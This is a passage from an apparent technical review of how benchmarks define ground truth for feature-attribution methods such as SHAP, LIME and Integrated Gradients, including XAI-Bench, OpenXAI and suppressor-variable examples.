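Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional removal should depend on the application. Marginal removal worked better in their loan experiment, and conditional removal worked better in their gene experiment. However, the gene experiment used a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. When they used an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, marginal removal recovered more of the true genes than it had with the lasso. A biologist could therefore get some of the benefit of conditional removal by keeping marginal removal and changing the model. Chen and colleagues also say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanation methods, so their position is less neutral than summaries usually suggest.

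Readers can easily confuse the two sides. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial, and cites Aas and Frye for the interventional approach and Sundararajan and Najmi for the observational one. Chen and colleagues place each of them on the opposite side.

Another way to approach the dispute is to ask why the features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces the conditional expectation with the expected output after an intervention on the features in the real world, so an intervention on one feature also changes the features it causes. This differs from the approach of Janzing and colleagues, who intervene only on the numbers entered into the model. Applied to f = 2x₁ with a correlation of 0.8, the method gives different answers depending on the causal story:

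| Reason for the correlation | v({2}) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | (2, 0) |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1.6 | (1.2, 0.8) |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0 | (2, 0) |
| x₁ and x₂ cause each other | 1.6 | (1.2, 0.8) |

The data look the same in all four cases. More generally, for linear models with two features, *Causal Shapley Values* shows that its attributions equal the marginal ones when a hidden cause explains the correlation and the conditional ones when the features cause each other. This makes conditional removal hard to interpret causally, because it treats x₂ as influencing x₁ when computing v({2}) and x₁ as influencing x₂ when computing v({1}).

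Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, traces the disagreement to the assumptions each rule makes in place of missing causal information. He concludes that conditional removal is causally unsound and that marginal removal is preferable. This is a strong argument against reading conditional attributions as causal effects. It is weaker against Covert and colleagues, whose argument concerns what a forecaster should predict from partial information, or against a biologist who only wants a list of promising genes.

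Some researchers have tried to combine the two rules. Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which intervenes on the kept features but averages only over inputs in a chosen region Z, normally the region where real data lie:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr]$$

The notation do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features in S to x_S instead of observing them. The simplest version of the method draws replacements as marginal removal does, uses a classifier to discard unrealistic inputs, and averages the model's output over the rest. The model's behavior outside Z can't affect the result, so the tricks described above no longer work. Taufiq and colleagues also find that the attributions are less sensitive to changes in the feature distribution than those from conditional removal.

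The compromise stops working when features are exact copies. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical binary features, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2, and the model returns x₁. To explain the input (1, 1), ManifoldShap keeps x₂ and draws x₁, which produces (1, 1) or (0, 1). It discards (0, 1) because that combination never occurs in the data. So v({2}) = 1, as under conditional removal, and the two features share the credit equally. A method that runs the model only on realistic inputs cannot detect from the outputs which copy the model uses.

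In an earlier attempt, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. Their example has two independent standard Gaussian features and the model exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output, so the product depends only on x₂. The method therefore gives x₁, the only feature the model uses, an attribution of zero.

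### How XAI-Bench computes its true values

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, avoid having to estimate conditional distributions by generating the features themselves. The simplest datasets in their library, XAI-Bench, have features from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, whose conditional distributions are also Gaussian and follow from a formula. If the features in S have the values x_S, the remaining features have this mean and covariance:

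$$\mu^*=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$$

$$\Sigma^*=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

Here μ and Σ are the original means and covariances, and the subscripts mark the entries for the kept and missing features. The library can draw missing values from this distribution, run the model on the completed inputs and average the outputs to estimate v(S). Repeating this for all 32 subsets of five features gives every v(S) needed to compute the Shapley values. The distribution is exact, but averaging over a finite number of draws leaves some sampling error.

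Liu and colleagues print a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the second formula. With a correlation of 0.5, knowing x₂ should reduce the variance of x₁ from 1 to 0.75, but the printed formula increases it to 1.25. This wouldn't matter for a linear model, where only the mean affects the result. For a model that returns 1 when x₁ is at least 0 and −1 otherwise, the expected output when x₂ = 1 would be 0.35 instead of the correct 0.44. The README for the *XAI-Bench* code repository doesn't give the formula, so the error could be only a misprint or could also affect the scores. Either way, the results for uncorrelated features are unaffected, because the second term is then zero.

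Each label is a sum of separate feature effects. In the five-feature linear dataset, the weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the piecewise constant dataset, the first three features contribute through step functions and the last two contribute nothing. One number, ρ, sets the correlation between every pair of features. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 training points and 100 test points, and repeated each experiment three times.

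They scored the explainers with five kinds of metric:

- GT-Shapley is the Pearson correlation between an explainer's attributions and the exact Shapley values.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions and the size of the change in output when one feature is removed.
- Monotonicity adds features in order of attribution, starting with the largest, and counts how often a feature changes the expected output more than the next one does.
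- Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict changes in the output after random noise is added to the features, and lower scores are better.
- ROAR retrains the model after removing the features that an explainer ranks highest.

By default, the conditional rule determines what "removed" means in the faithfulness and monotonicity metrics as well as in the Shapley metric. The monotonicity formula seems to contain a misprint, because its inequality points the opposite way from the description in the text.

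### What the scores compared

At a correlation of 0.5, the GT-Shapley scores were 0.930 for SHAPR, 0.810 for SHAP, and −0.127 for breakDown, but breakDown had the best monotonicity score, 0.562. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates conditional distributions using one of Aas and colleagues' methods. BreakDown adds features one at a time in a single order and records how the average output changes.

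SHAPR may lead because it is more accurate, or only because it estimates the same quantity as the benchmark while SHAP estimates a different one. One way to tell is to work out how a perfect marginal method would score. The table below gives exact values for the linear model with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, when every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5. The expected value of a missing feature, given the kept ones, is then the sum of the kept features divided by one more than their number.

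| Input | Exact marginal values | Exact conditional values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) | (2.64, 2.32, 2.00, 1.68, 1.36) | 1.00 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | (4, −3, 2, −1, 0) | (5.08, −5.26, 3.48, −3.18, 1.88) | 0.95 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1.91, −1.55, −1.19, 2.10, 3.55) | 0.43 |

For the last input, a marginal method that made no errors would score only 0.43. The conditional values give the largest attribution to the fifth feature, which the model doesn't use, because its high value suggests that the other features should have been high too. For the first input, the marginal and conditional values also differ for the unused feature, but the same method would score a perfect 1 because one set of values is a shifted and rescaled version of the other.

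In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues explained a neural network trained on uncorrelated features, for which the marginal and conditional values are the same. SHAP scored 0.992 and SHAPR 0.998. Comparing scores across two versions of a paper is rough, but SHAPR's lead was 0.006 without correlation and 0.120 with it. This also suggests that most of the lead comes from SHAPR sharing the benchmark's definition of truth.

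The benchmark's implementation of SHAPR scored 0.930 without assuming that the features were Gaussian, although they were. It estimated the conditional distributions from similar rows of data, and its shortfall from 1 reflects errors in those estimates. SHAPR also had an advantage over the other explainers because Liu and colleagues tuned one of its settings and left the others at their defaults. It was much slower than SHAP, taking 324 seconds rather than 4 to explain 100 predictions with five features.

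The score for breakDown is harder to explain. The labels are sums of separate effects, so a model that has learned them well should be nearly additive. In an additive model, the order of the features doesn't matter under marginal removal, so breakDown should give almost the same attributions as SHAP. Its score of −0.127, compared with SHAP's 0.810, suggests an implementation error, such as returning the attributions in a different order from the features. Liu and colleagues don't report such an error, but the score is weak evidence against the method itself.

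BreakDown's winning monotonicity score of 0.562 doesn't mean much either. In the earlier results for uncorrelated features, an explainer that returned random numbers scored 0.538 on this metric, and SHAP scored 0.720. BreakDown's score is close to the random one, as one would expect if its attributions had become scrambled. On a version of the metric that starts with the least important features, no explainer scored better than random numbers, and Liu and colleagues concluded that this version wasn't helpful for that dataset and model.

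XAI-Bench also includes an imitation of a real dataset of 4,898 white wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality rating. The imitation has Gaussian features with the same covariances as the real measurements, and its labels are based on the ratings of similar real wines. SHAPR again came closest to the conditional Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.945 against 0.815 for SHAP and 0.692 for LIME. The faithfulness results were less consistent because the earlier version of the paper measured faithfulness in two ways. MAPLE, an explainer that relies on similar training examples, scored −0.007 when the test removed one feature from the complete input and 0.556 when it added one to an empty input. LIME rose from 0.237 to 0.595, which put it ahead of SHAPR. The choice of faithfulness measure can therefore change the ranking even when the removal rule stays the same.

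Repeating the comparison with marginal values as the truth would check SHAPR's lead. The paper says that the library supports this for every metric, but reports no results for it. The command-line options in the repository's README cover the dataset, model, explainer, metric and correlation, but not the removal rule. For a linear model, the outcome is easy to predict because the correlation between two lists is the same whichever one is treated as the truth. An exact marginal method would score 1, and an exact conditional method would score 0.43 on the last input in the table above.

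In the earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues recommended the interventional rule for finding genes that affect a drug response and the observational rule for explaining a loan model. In the later version, they swapped the two recommendations, in agreement with Chen and colleagues. Anyone who followed the earlier advice would have tested their explainer against the wrong ground truth for their purpose.

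Other researchers have since used the benchmark to evaluate new methods. *IG2* (2024), which introduces a gradient-based explainer, reports scores on all five kinds of metric. It describes GT-Shapley as a correlation with "the ground-truth Shapley values", which suggests that there is only one set of such values. A gradient explainer with a baseline doesn't try to estimate conditional expectations, so its score on correlated data would partly measure how much the two definitions differ.

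### Errors in estimating conditional distributions

Conditional Shapley values for real data are always estimates, and their errors can be systematic. SHAPR averages over rows of data, giving more weight to rows whose kept features are close to the input's. A parameter σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The average is noisy if σ is very small, because only a few rows count, and a very large σ weights all rows about equally, which amounts to marginal removal.

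In the first example, where f = 2x₁ and the correlation is 0.8, bell-shaped weights of width σ centred on x₂ = 1 estimate the mean of x₁ as 0.8/(1 + σ²), even with unlimited data. Liu and colleagues set σ to 0.4, which gives 0.69 instead of the correct 0.8. The attributions become 1.31 and 0.69, compared with the exact conditional values of 1.2 and 0.8. The error moves them toward the marginal values of 2 and 0, so an imperfect conditional method may unintentionally mix the two definitions.

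A method that assumes the right type of distribution avoids this bias. With Gaussian features, the only unknown in this example is the correlation, and 1,000 rows are enough to estimate a correlation of 0.8 to within about 0.01. The attribution of the unused feature would be off by the same amount. Real features are often skewed, categorical or related in more complicated ways, and then the Gaussian formula can be wrong no matter how many rows there are.

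Frye and colleagues offer two alternatives that don't assume a particular distribution. One is to train a generative model to fill in missing features, and the other is to train a model to predict v(S) directly from the features kept. They find the second more accurate and stable but less flexible. Taufiq and colleagues object that this second model is harder to train than the model being explained, because it has to predict well for every subset of features.

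Later comparisons of conditional estimators covered many more methods than XAI-Bench did and found no single best one. Methods that assume a type of distribution were generally the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. When the distribution was unknown, generative models did well, as did regression models similar in form to the model being explained. Regression methods tended to be slow to train but quick to use, while methods that draw samples tended to be the opposite. XAI-Bench, which ranked SHAPR first in 2021, compared this one conditional estimator with a handful of mostly non-conditional methods.

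These comparisons measure error against conditional values, so they can help someone who has already chosen that definition, but they can't justify the choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compares eight versions of the Shapley value on five risk datasets, including real fraud cases. Nobody knows the exact conditional distributions for such data, so the study relies on deletion tests, other numerical measures and the work of human analysts.

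## Additive functions scored by coefficients, contributions or small steps

When features are independent, marginal and conditional removal agree, but researchers can still derive different ground-truth values from the same formula. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 0.9). The coefficients, 3 and 1, make x₁ look more important, but the terms' contributions to the output, 0.3 and 0.9, make x₂ look more important. Benchmarks have used both coefficients and contributions as ground truth, and an explainer can score very well against one and barely beat random guessing against the other.

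### A benchmark built on small steps

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues wanted a benchmark for tables whose true values describe a trained model and can differ from one input to the next. Their data have three features, each of which takes one of the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

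and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network with three layers of 128 units to predict this label from about 4 million samples. (The grid has only 101³, or about 1.03 million, different inputs, so many samples must be repeats.) The network returns the probability that the label is 1, and its precision and recall are both 0.98.

To get the true importance of feature j, they lower that feature by one level, leave the other two alone and run the network again:

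$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_j\text{ lowered by }1/100)$$

Here f is the trained network, not the sine formula. Over such a short step, the change in output is almost exactly the slope times the length of the step:

$$g_j\approx\frac{1}{100}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The factor of 1/100 is the same for every feature, so it has no effect when the benchmark compares relative importance. The true values therefore measure local sensitivity, or how much the output changes when each feature changes slightly.

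The main score is called similarity. It scales the true values and the explainer's scores so that each list adds up to 1, takes the smaller of the two entries for each feature, and adds these up:

$$\text{SIM}(e,g)=\sum_j\min(e_j,g_j)$$

A perfect match scores 1, and two lists that credit entirely different features score 0.

| Explainer | What it compares the input with | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
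| Gradient | Nothing (slope at the input) | 0.980 |
| LORE | Artificial neighbours of the input | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | Zeros | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | Zeros | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | Zeros | 0.601 |
| LIME | Zeros | 0.560 |

The true values approximate the size of the partial derivative, which is what Gradient returns, so its near-perfect score mostly shows that 0.01 is a small step. LORE fits a decision tree to inputs generated near the one being explained. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a baseline, and KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works with any model. The four explainers that used zeros as replacements ranked in the bottom four.

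With the formula 3x₁ + x₂, an explainer can score poorly on this test without making a mistake. At (0.1, 0.9), lowering each feature by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.03 and 0.01, so the true shares are (0.75, 0.25). Replacing each feature with zero reduces the output by 0.3 and 0.9, which gives shares of (0.25, 0.75). The exact Shapley values for a baseline of zeros give the same shares after scaling. These shares have a similarity to the truth of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while the gradient scores 1. An explainer that always split the credit equally, regardless of the model, would score 0.75.

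The sine formula can produce a larger gap. At (1, 0.18, 0.18) the sum is 0.605, just above the threshold. Replacing x₁ with zero would reduce it to 0.105 and change the label. But a sine curve is flat at its peak, so lowering x₁ by one level reduces the sum by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0038 for x₂ and 0.0019 for x₃. x₁ therefore gets 83% of the credit when features are scored by contribution from zero and 1% when they are scored by small steps, and the similarity between the two sets of shares is 0.18. The network only approximates the formula, so its values will differ somewhat, but its accuracy requires it to follow the formula fairly closely near the threshold.

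Estimation error probably explains little of KernelSHAP's low score. Three features have only six subsets that are neither empty nor complete, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues allowed the method 25 samples. They take their results, including those from separate tests on images and time series, as evidence that no current explainer is consistently faithful to the model. The scores for the table could equally mean that four of the six explainers compute a different quantity from the one the benchmark uses as ground truth.

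It's also hard to say how bad a similarity of 0.6 is, because the results for the table don't include a trivial explainer for comparison. Splitting the credit equally, for example, scores 0.76 when all three features have the same value, where the slopes of the sine formula are in the ratio 4:2:1.

### Are small steps a neutral choice?

One reason Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give for their definition is that it needs no external baseline. Nobody has to pick a single reference input, but each feature is still compared with its own value minus 0.01. The step size is also a choice. With 100 steps between 0 and 1, x₁ in the sine example gets almost nothing. If the grid had only the levels 0 and 1, lowering a feature from 1 would mean replacing it with zero, and x₁ would get its full contribution of 0.5.

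Setting x₁ to zero keeps the input on the grid just as lowering it by 0.01 does, because zero is a legal level in this dataset and the grid contains every combination of levels. Both changes therefore avoid giving the network an unfamiliar kind of input. This is an advantage over replacing pixels in a photograph with gray, but it isn't a reason to prefer small steps to a baseline of zeros.

The definition also doesn't work for a feature at 0, which has no lower level on the grid. About 3% of the inputs have at least one such feature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't specify a rule for them. Leaving the feature at 0 would make its true importance zero, although the sine formula is steepest there. On the formula, that rule would lower the gradient's average similarity by roughly 0.01, a large part of its shortfall from a perfect score. Stepping down to −0.01 would avoid this but would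 use a value outside the grid.

Their stronger argument is that the true values come from running the network, so they stay correct even where the network has learned the labelling rule badly. Small steps are also mathematically convenient. The effects of two tiny changes hardly interact, so removing each feature on its own gives almost the same result as averaging over all orders, as the Shapley value does.

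Local sensitivity suits a user who can change each feature only slightly and wants to know which change would help most. It is less suitable for someone asking why the network is confident. If the network gives a probability of 0.9999, a step of 0.01 might change only the sixth decimal place. Similarity scales these changes to add up to 1, so such an input counts as much as one on the threshold.

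### Coefficients as the truth

Earlier benchmarks often took the ground truth directly from an equation. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Cortez and Embrechts proposed one of the first in 2013, which used the weights of a known function as the importance of its features. The sine formula comes from that work. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that the same weights apply to every input, whereas a feature's effect in a nonlinear function can vary from input to input.

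Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, also start from equations. Their smallest dataset has 54 loan applications described by job condition, credit score and debt, and they label an application as accepted if their equation gives at least 32. The equation contains squares, cubes and fourth powers, so it has no single coefficient for each feature. To get coefficients in LIME's format, they fit a linear regression for each application to the most similar ones in the dataset, using LIME's own settings, and treat the fitted coefficients as the truth.

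LIME put all three features in the right order 18% of the time, barely more than the 17% expected from a random order, even though the network it was explaining classified all 54 applications correctly. The true coefficients also changed with LIME's settings. With 5 samples instead of 25, many became zero, because a regression on so few points often found no effect. LIME's average closeness to the truth then rose from 0.47 to 0.60, an improvement Amiri and colleagues call artificial. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that a ground truth built this way can test only LIME, and that using it assumes LIME's procedure is sound.

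*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) trains a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features to a probability, on each of eight datasets, seven of them real. It uses the coefficients more directly, taking them as the true attributions for every input. The table gives the average rank correlation between these coefficients and each explainer's scores.

| Explainer | Home loans | Income | Diabetes |
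|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 | 0.986 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 | −0.047 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.291 | 0.215 | −0.047 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | −0.076 |

On the diabetes data, SHAP did about as well as random numbers. Its results are very close to those of Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and on two of the datasets they agree to three decimal places. The two methods work quite differently, so this agreement suggests that both computed contributions correctly and that the benchmark scored them against coefficients.

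The perfect score for Integrated Gradients depends on a software setting that multiplies the average slope along the method's path by the distance from the baseline to the input. The setting is normally on, but Agarwal and colleagues turned it off. In a logistic regression, the average slopes are always proportional to the coefficients, so the method was guaranteed a perfect score. With the setting on and a baseline of zeros, the method's scores would be proportional to those of Gradient × Input, and its rank correlation on the home loans would be 0.291.

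LIME's settings matter as much. In OpenXAI, LIME estimates slopes by adding small amounts of noise to the input and fitting a line to the model's responses. In the September 2026 benchmark, it replaced features with zeros and came last.

OpenXAI also includes a check that needs no ground truth. It adds a little random noise to the features an explainer ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. On the home loans, the prediction moved by 0.076 for Gradient and LIME, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. These results are not independent confirmation, because slight noise again tests local sensitivity and so favours the same methods.

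Coefficients have advantages as ground truth because they need no baseline and show clearly how the output changes when a feature increases by one unit. But they depend on the unit. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100 without changing its contribution. Agarwal and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, which makes the coefficients comparable but also makes each one depend on its feature's largest and smallest values in the data.

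Coefficients are also the wrong target for SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, describes a family of explainers whose attributions add up to approximately the model's output. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 0.9), the coefficients add up to 4, but the output is 1.2.

### Contributions as the truth

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) criticize earlier studies for comparing SHAP and LIME with raw coefficients. They use models that are sums of terms, each using one or more features, and take the amount each term adds to the output as the ground truth. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 0.9), these amounts are 0.3 and 0.9.

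They then convert each explainer's scores to the same quantity. SHAP measures contributions relative to a background sample, so they add back each term's average contribution. If both features average 0.5, SHAP returns 3(0.1 − 0.5) = −1.2 for x₁ and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for x₂. Adding the average contributions of 1.5 and 0.5 gives 0.3 and 0.9. LIME returns coefficients for standardized features, so they undo the standardization and multiply each coefficient by the feature's value.

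Some terms, such as x₁x₂, combine features, while the explainers give one score per feature. The MatchEffects algorithm links terms to scores that share a feature and compares the totals within each linked group. For the model x₁x₂ + x₃, it compares the sum of the scores for x₁ and x₂ with the value of x₁x₂. The comparison is fair to all explainers, but it doesn't test how they divide the credit within a group. If one term used every feature, any explainer whose scores added up to the output would pass. Carmichael and Scheirer recognize this problem and report a separate measure of how closely the groups match.

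By this standard, SHAP's average cosine distance from the truth, where 0 means the same direction, was never above 0.003 on three real tabular datasets. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. So SHAP is nearly perfect here, although it had trouble beating random scores on OpenXAI's diabetes data, and LIME has fallen from a close second behind the gradient methods to a distant second or worse.

LIME's decline comes partly from converting its slopes to contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. Suppose a model contains the term x² and x is 3. The term contributes 9, but its slope is 6, so an explainer that found the slope exactly would get 6 × 3 = 18 after the conversion. The conversion recovers the contribution only if the term is a straight line through zero. The theory in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) is more favorable to LIME. For a sum of single-feature terms,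 LIME's score for a feature depends only on that feature's term, and an unused feature gets zero.

Carmichael and Scheirer also tested about 2,000 synthetic formulas, and all the explainers did worse as the number of features and interactions grew. They were surprised that SHAPR did worse than ordinary SHAP. On a model of Boston house prices, for example, SHAPR's distance was 0.111 and SHAP's was 0.001. SHAPR estimates conditional values, which were the ground truth on XAI-Bench, where it led. Here the ground truth is the contributions of the formula's terms, so SHAPR may have estimated conditional values accurately and still scored poorly.

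### The blame problem

A low score can also come from the model rather than the explainer. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that it is often unclear which is to blame when an explanation fails a test. If the true values come from the rule that generated the data, the model may have learned a different rule. He finds versions of this problem in tests that remove features, tests that randomize a model's parameters, and studies with human judges. He exempts only tests that take the true values from an interpretable model, such as a linear regression, and then apply the explainer to that same model.

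Agarwal and colleagues built OpenXAI's synthetic dataset to try to avoid the problem, in particular the case where a model relies on features that are only correlated with the ones that determined the label. The generator makes well-separated clusters, with independent features inside each cluster, and randomly chooses which features determine the label in each one. They argue that the most accurate possible model must use the same features as the generator.

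Akhavan Rahnama plots a network trained on data of this type and finds a cluster that the supposedly irrelevant feature separates from points with a different label. Because the labelling rule differs between clusters, the network has to identify a point's cluster to predict its label, and a feature that has no effect on the label within a cluster can still help with that. OpenXAI's own network was also only 90% accurate on the synthetic data, which matters because of the limit that Lee and colleagues pointed out in the guarantee.

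Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generated classifiers from known rules or formulas instead of training them. For a classifier based on a formula, the ground truth is the slope of the formula at the nearest point on the boundary between the classes. Akhavan Rahnama includes this among the methods with a blame problem, because he trains a separate model on data from the formula. But according to the documentation for teex, a software package that includes the method, Guidotti intended it to produce transparent classifiers, not datasets. If the explainer is applied to the generated classifier, there is no second model to blame. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that the method can't evaluate explainers that need access to a trained network's internals.

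Akhavan Rahnama prefers a ground truth that he and his co-authors call the model-intrinsic additive score. For logistic regression, each feature's score is its coefficient times its value, and the scores add up to the log-odds of the predicted class. A summary of that work, *evaluating local explanations with mias*, reports that LIME and KernelSHAP explain linear regression faithfully but fail on logistic regression and naive Bayes.

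He rejects OpenXAI's coefficients because they are the same for every input, and he thinks a local explanation should depend on the input. That is a good reason to prefer contributions when explaining what produced a particular output. But in a logistic regression, a small change to a feature has the same effect on the log-odds for every input. He also criticizes tests that replace features with their averages, because they give no importance to a feature that already equals its average. His own score likewise gives no importance to a feature whose value is zero, because multiplying coefficients by values implies a baseline of zeros.

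The September 2026 benchmark avoids the blame problem because its true values come from the network being explained. It still gives low scores to methods that may have correctly computed the quantity they define, so taking the true values from the right model doesn't settle which property of that model they should measure.

### AGOP-IxG and a truth that changes between tasks

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) tests a new explainer on three synthetic tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. The true formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. In the linear task, a feature's ground-truth value is the size of its coefficient times its distance from its average, which equals the size of its marginal Shapley value. In the two nonlinear tasks, the ground-truth value is the slope of the true class score times the feature's value.

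The second definition counts interactions twice. For example, one of the class scores is x₀x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1, 1), slope times value is 1 for each of the three features, so each gets a third of the credit. Shapley values with a baseline of zeros are ½, ½ and 1, so x₂ gets half of the credit.

The new method multiplies slopes by distances from the average, as Gradient × Input nearly does, but first passes the slopes through a filter. The filter keeps the directions in which slopes are large across the training data and suppresses the rest. AGOP-IxG had the best rank correlation on all three tasks:

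| Explainer | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

SHAP and the benchmark define importance in the same way on the linear task, so the gap in SHAP's score of 0.642 must come from errors in its estimates or from differences between the trained network and the formula. For example, a feature that raises all three class scores equally doesn't change which is highest, so it has no effect on the label and the network can ignore it, but the benchmark still gives it credit.

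The network may also use features that the formula doesn't. Katakam excludes misclassified inputs for this reason, but a network can still use those features when it classifies an input correctly. On the nonlinear tasks, the networks correctly classified every training example despite the noise in the labels, but only about 85% of new examples. They had evidently memorized some of the noise, possibly using the irrelevant features.

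That matters for the share of credit given to irrelevant features, where AGOP-IxG has its clearest lead. On the linear task, that share was 7% for AGOP-IxG, 16% for SHAP and 30% for Gradient × Input. The filter is removing errors if the network ignores those features, but if the network uses them for some predictions, the filter is hiding that use and the method scores better as a result. Replacing the irrelevant features with their averages and running the network again would help to tell these cases apart, but Katakam doesn't report such a test.

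## Suppressor variables and ground truth defined by association with the label

Katakam's networks may have used irrelevant features because they had memorized noise, but a feature unrelated to the label can also improve a model's predictions. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Healthy blood pressure rises with age, so a model can detect the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age, even though age alone doesn't predict the disease. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable in this case because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

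Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They think an explanation shouldn't present age as important here. Their group has built several benchmarks on this principle, on which an explainer can lose points for correctly reporting what a model does.

### Three answers for one prediction

Let z and n be independent standard normal variables. The target is z, and the model receives two features, x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which cancels n and recovers z exactly. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, it predicts 2.

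Marginal and conditional removal agree that v(∅) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 2. They differ when one feature is missing:

- Under marginal removal, the missing feature averages 0 whatever the other one is. So v({1}) = 1 − 0 = 1 and v({2}) = 0 − (−1) = 1.
- Under conditional removal, knowing that x₁ = 1 changes what to expect of x₂. Since z and n vary equally, half of x₁ is noise on average, which gives v({1}) = 1 − ½ = ½. If x₂ = −1, then x₁ averages −1 as well, so v({2}) = −1 − (−1) = 0.

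| Removal rule | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½[(1 − 0) + (2 − 1)] = 1 | ½[(1 − 0) + (2 − 1)] = 1 |
| Conditional | ½[(½ − 0) + (2 − 0)] = 1.25 | ½[(0 − 0) + (2 − ½)] = 0.75 |

If ground truth is defined by association with the label, x₂ gets a score of zero because n is independent of z. This definition doesn't determine an exact score for x₁, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the target. If the scores had to add up to the prediction, x₁ would get the full 2.

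Conditional removal partly agrees with this answer. Adding x₂ to the empty set leaves v at 0, as it should for an uninformative feature. But the Shapley value also includes the order in which x₂ is added second, and there it raises v from ½ to 2.

### Why the true value should be zero

Haufe and colleagues call their requirement the statistical association property. If an explainer gives feature j a score $e_j$ that indicates importance, the feature must be statistically associated with the target y:

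$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; x_j\not\perp y$$

The argument for defining ground truth by association with the label is based on how people use explanations. A radiologist who sees that a model relies on features with no link to cancer may dismiss the model as faulty. A scientist may follow up a highlighted gene, expecting it to be related to the disease. Both take "important" to mean "informative about the outcome", an assumption that is false for suppressors.

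Discrimination is a harder case. A hiring model that puts weight on sex may be using a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing a sex-related distortion from another feature, which makes its output less dependent on sex. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in images. When an explainer highlights a watermark, the attributions alone don't show whether the model predicts the label from it or uses it only to cancel noise.

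The property is a necessary condition, but a weak one, because an explainer that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. An association with the label also does not make a feature a useful target for intervention. In the worked example, x₁ is a consequence of z, so changing x₁ would not change z.

### Activation patterns and the linear benchmark

The problem exists even for linear models, which people often regard as easy to interpret. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the label is −1 or 1, x₁ is the label plus noise, and x₂ is only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weight of the suppressor, x₂, is slightly larger in magnitude than the weight of x₁.

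Haufe and co-authors proposed a remedy in 2014, called an activation pattern. Instead of reading importance from a model's weights w, one computes how each feature varies with the model's output:

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

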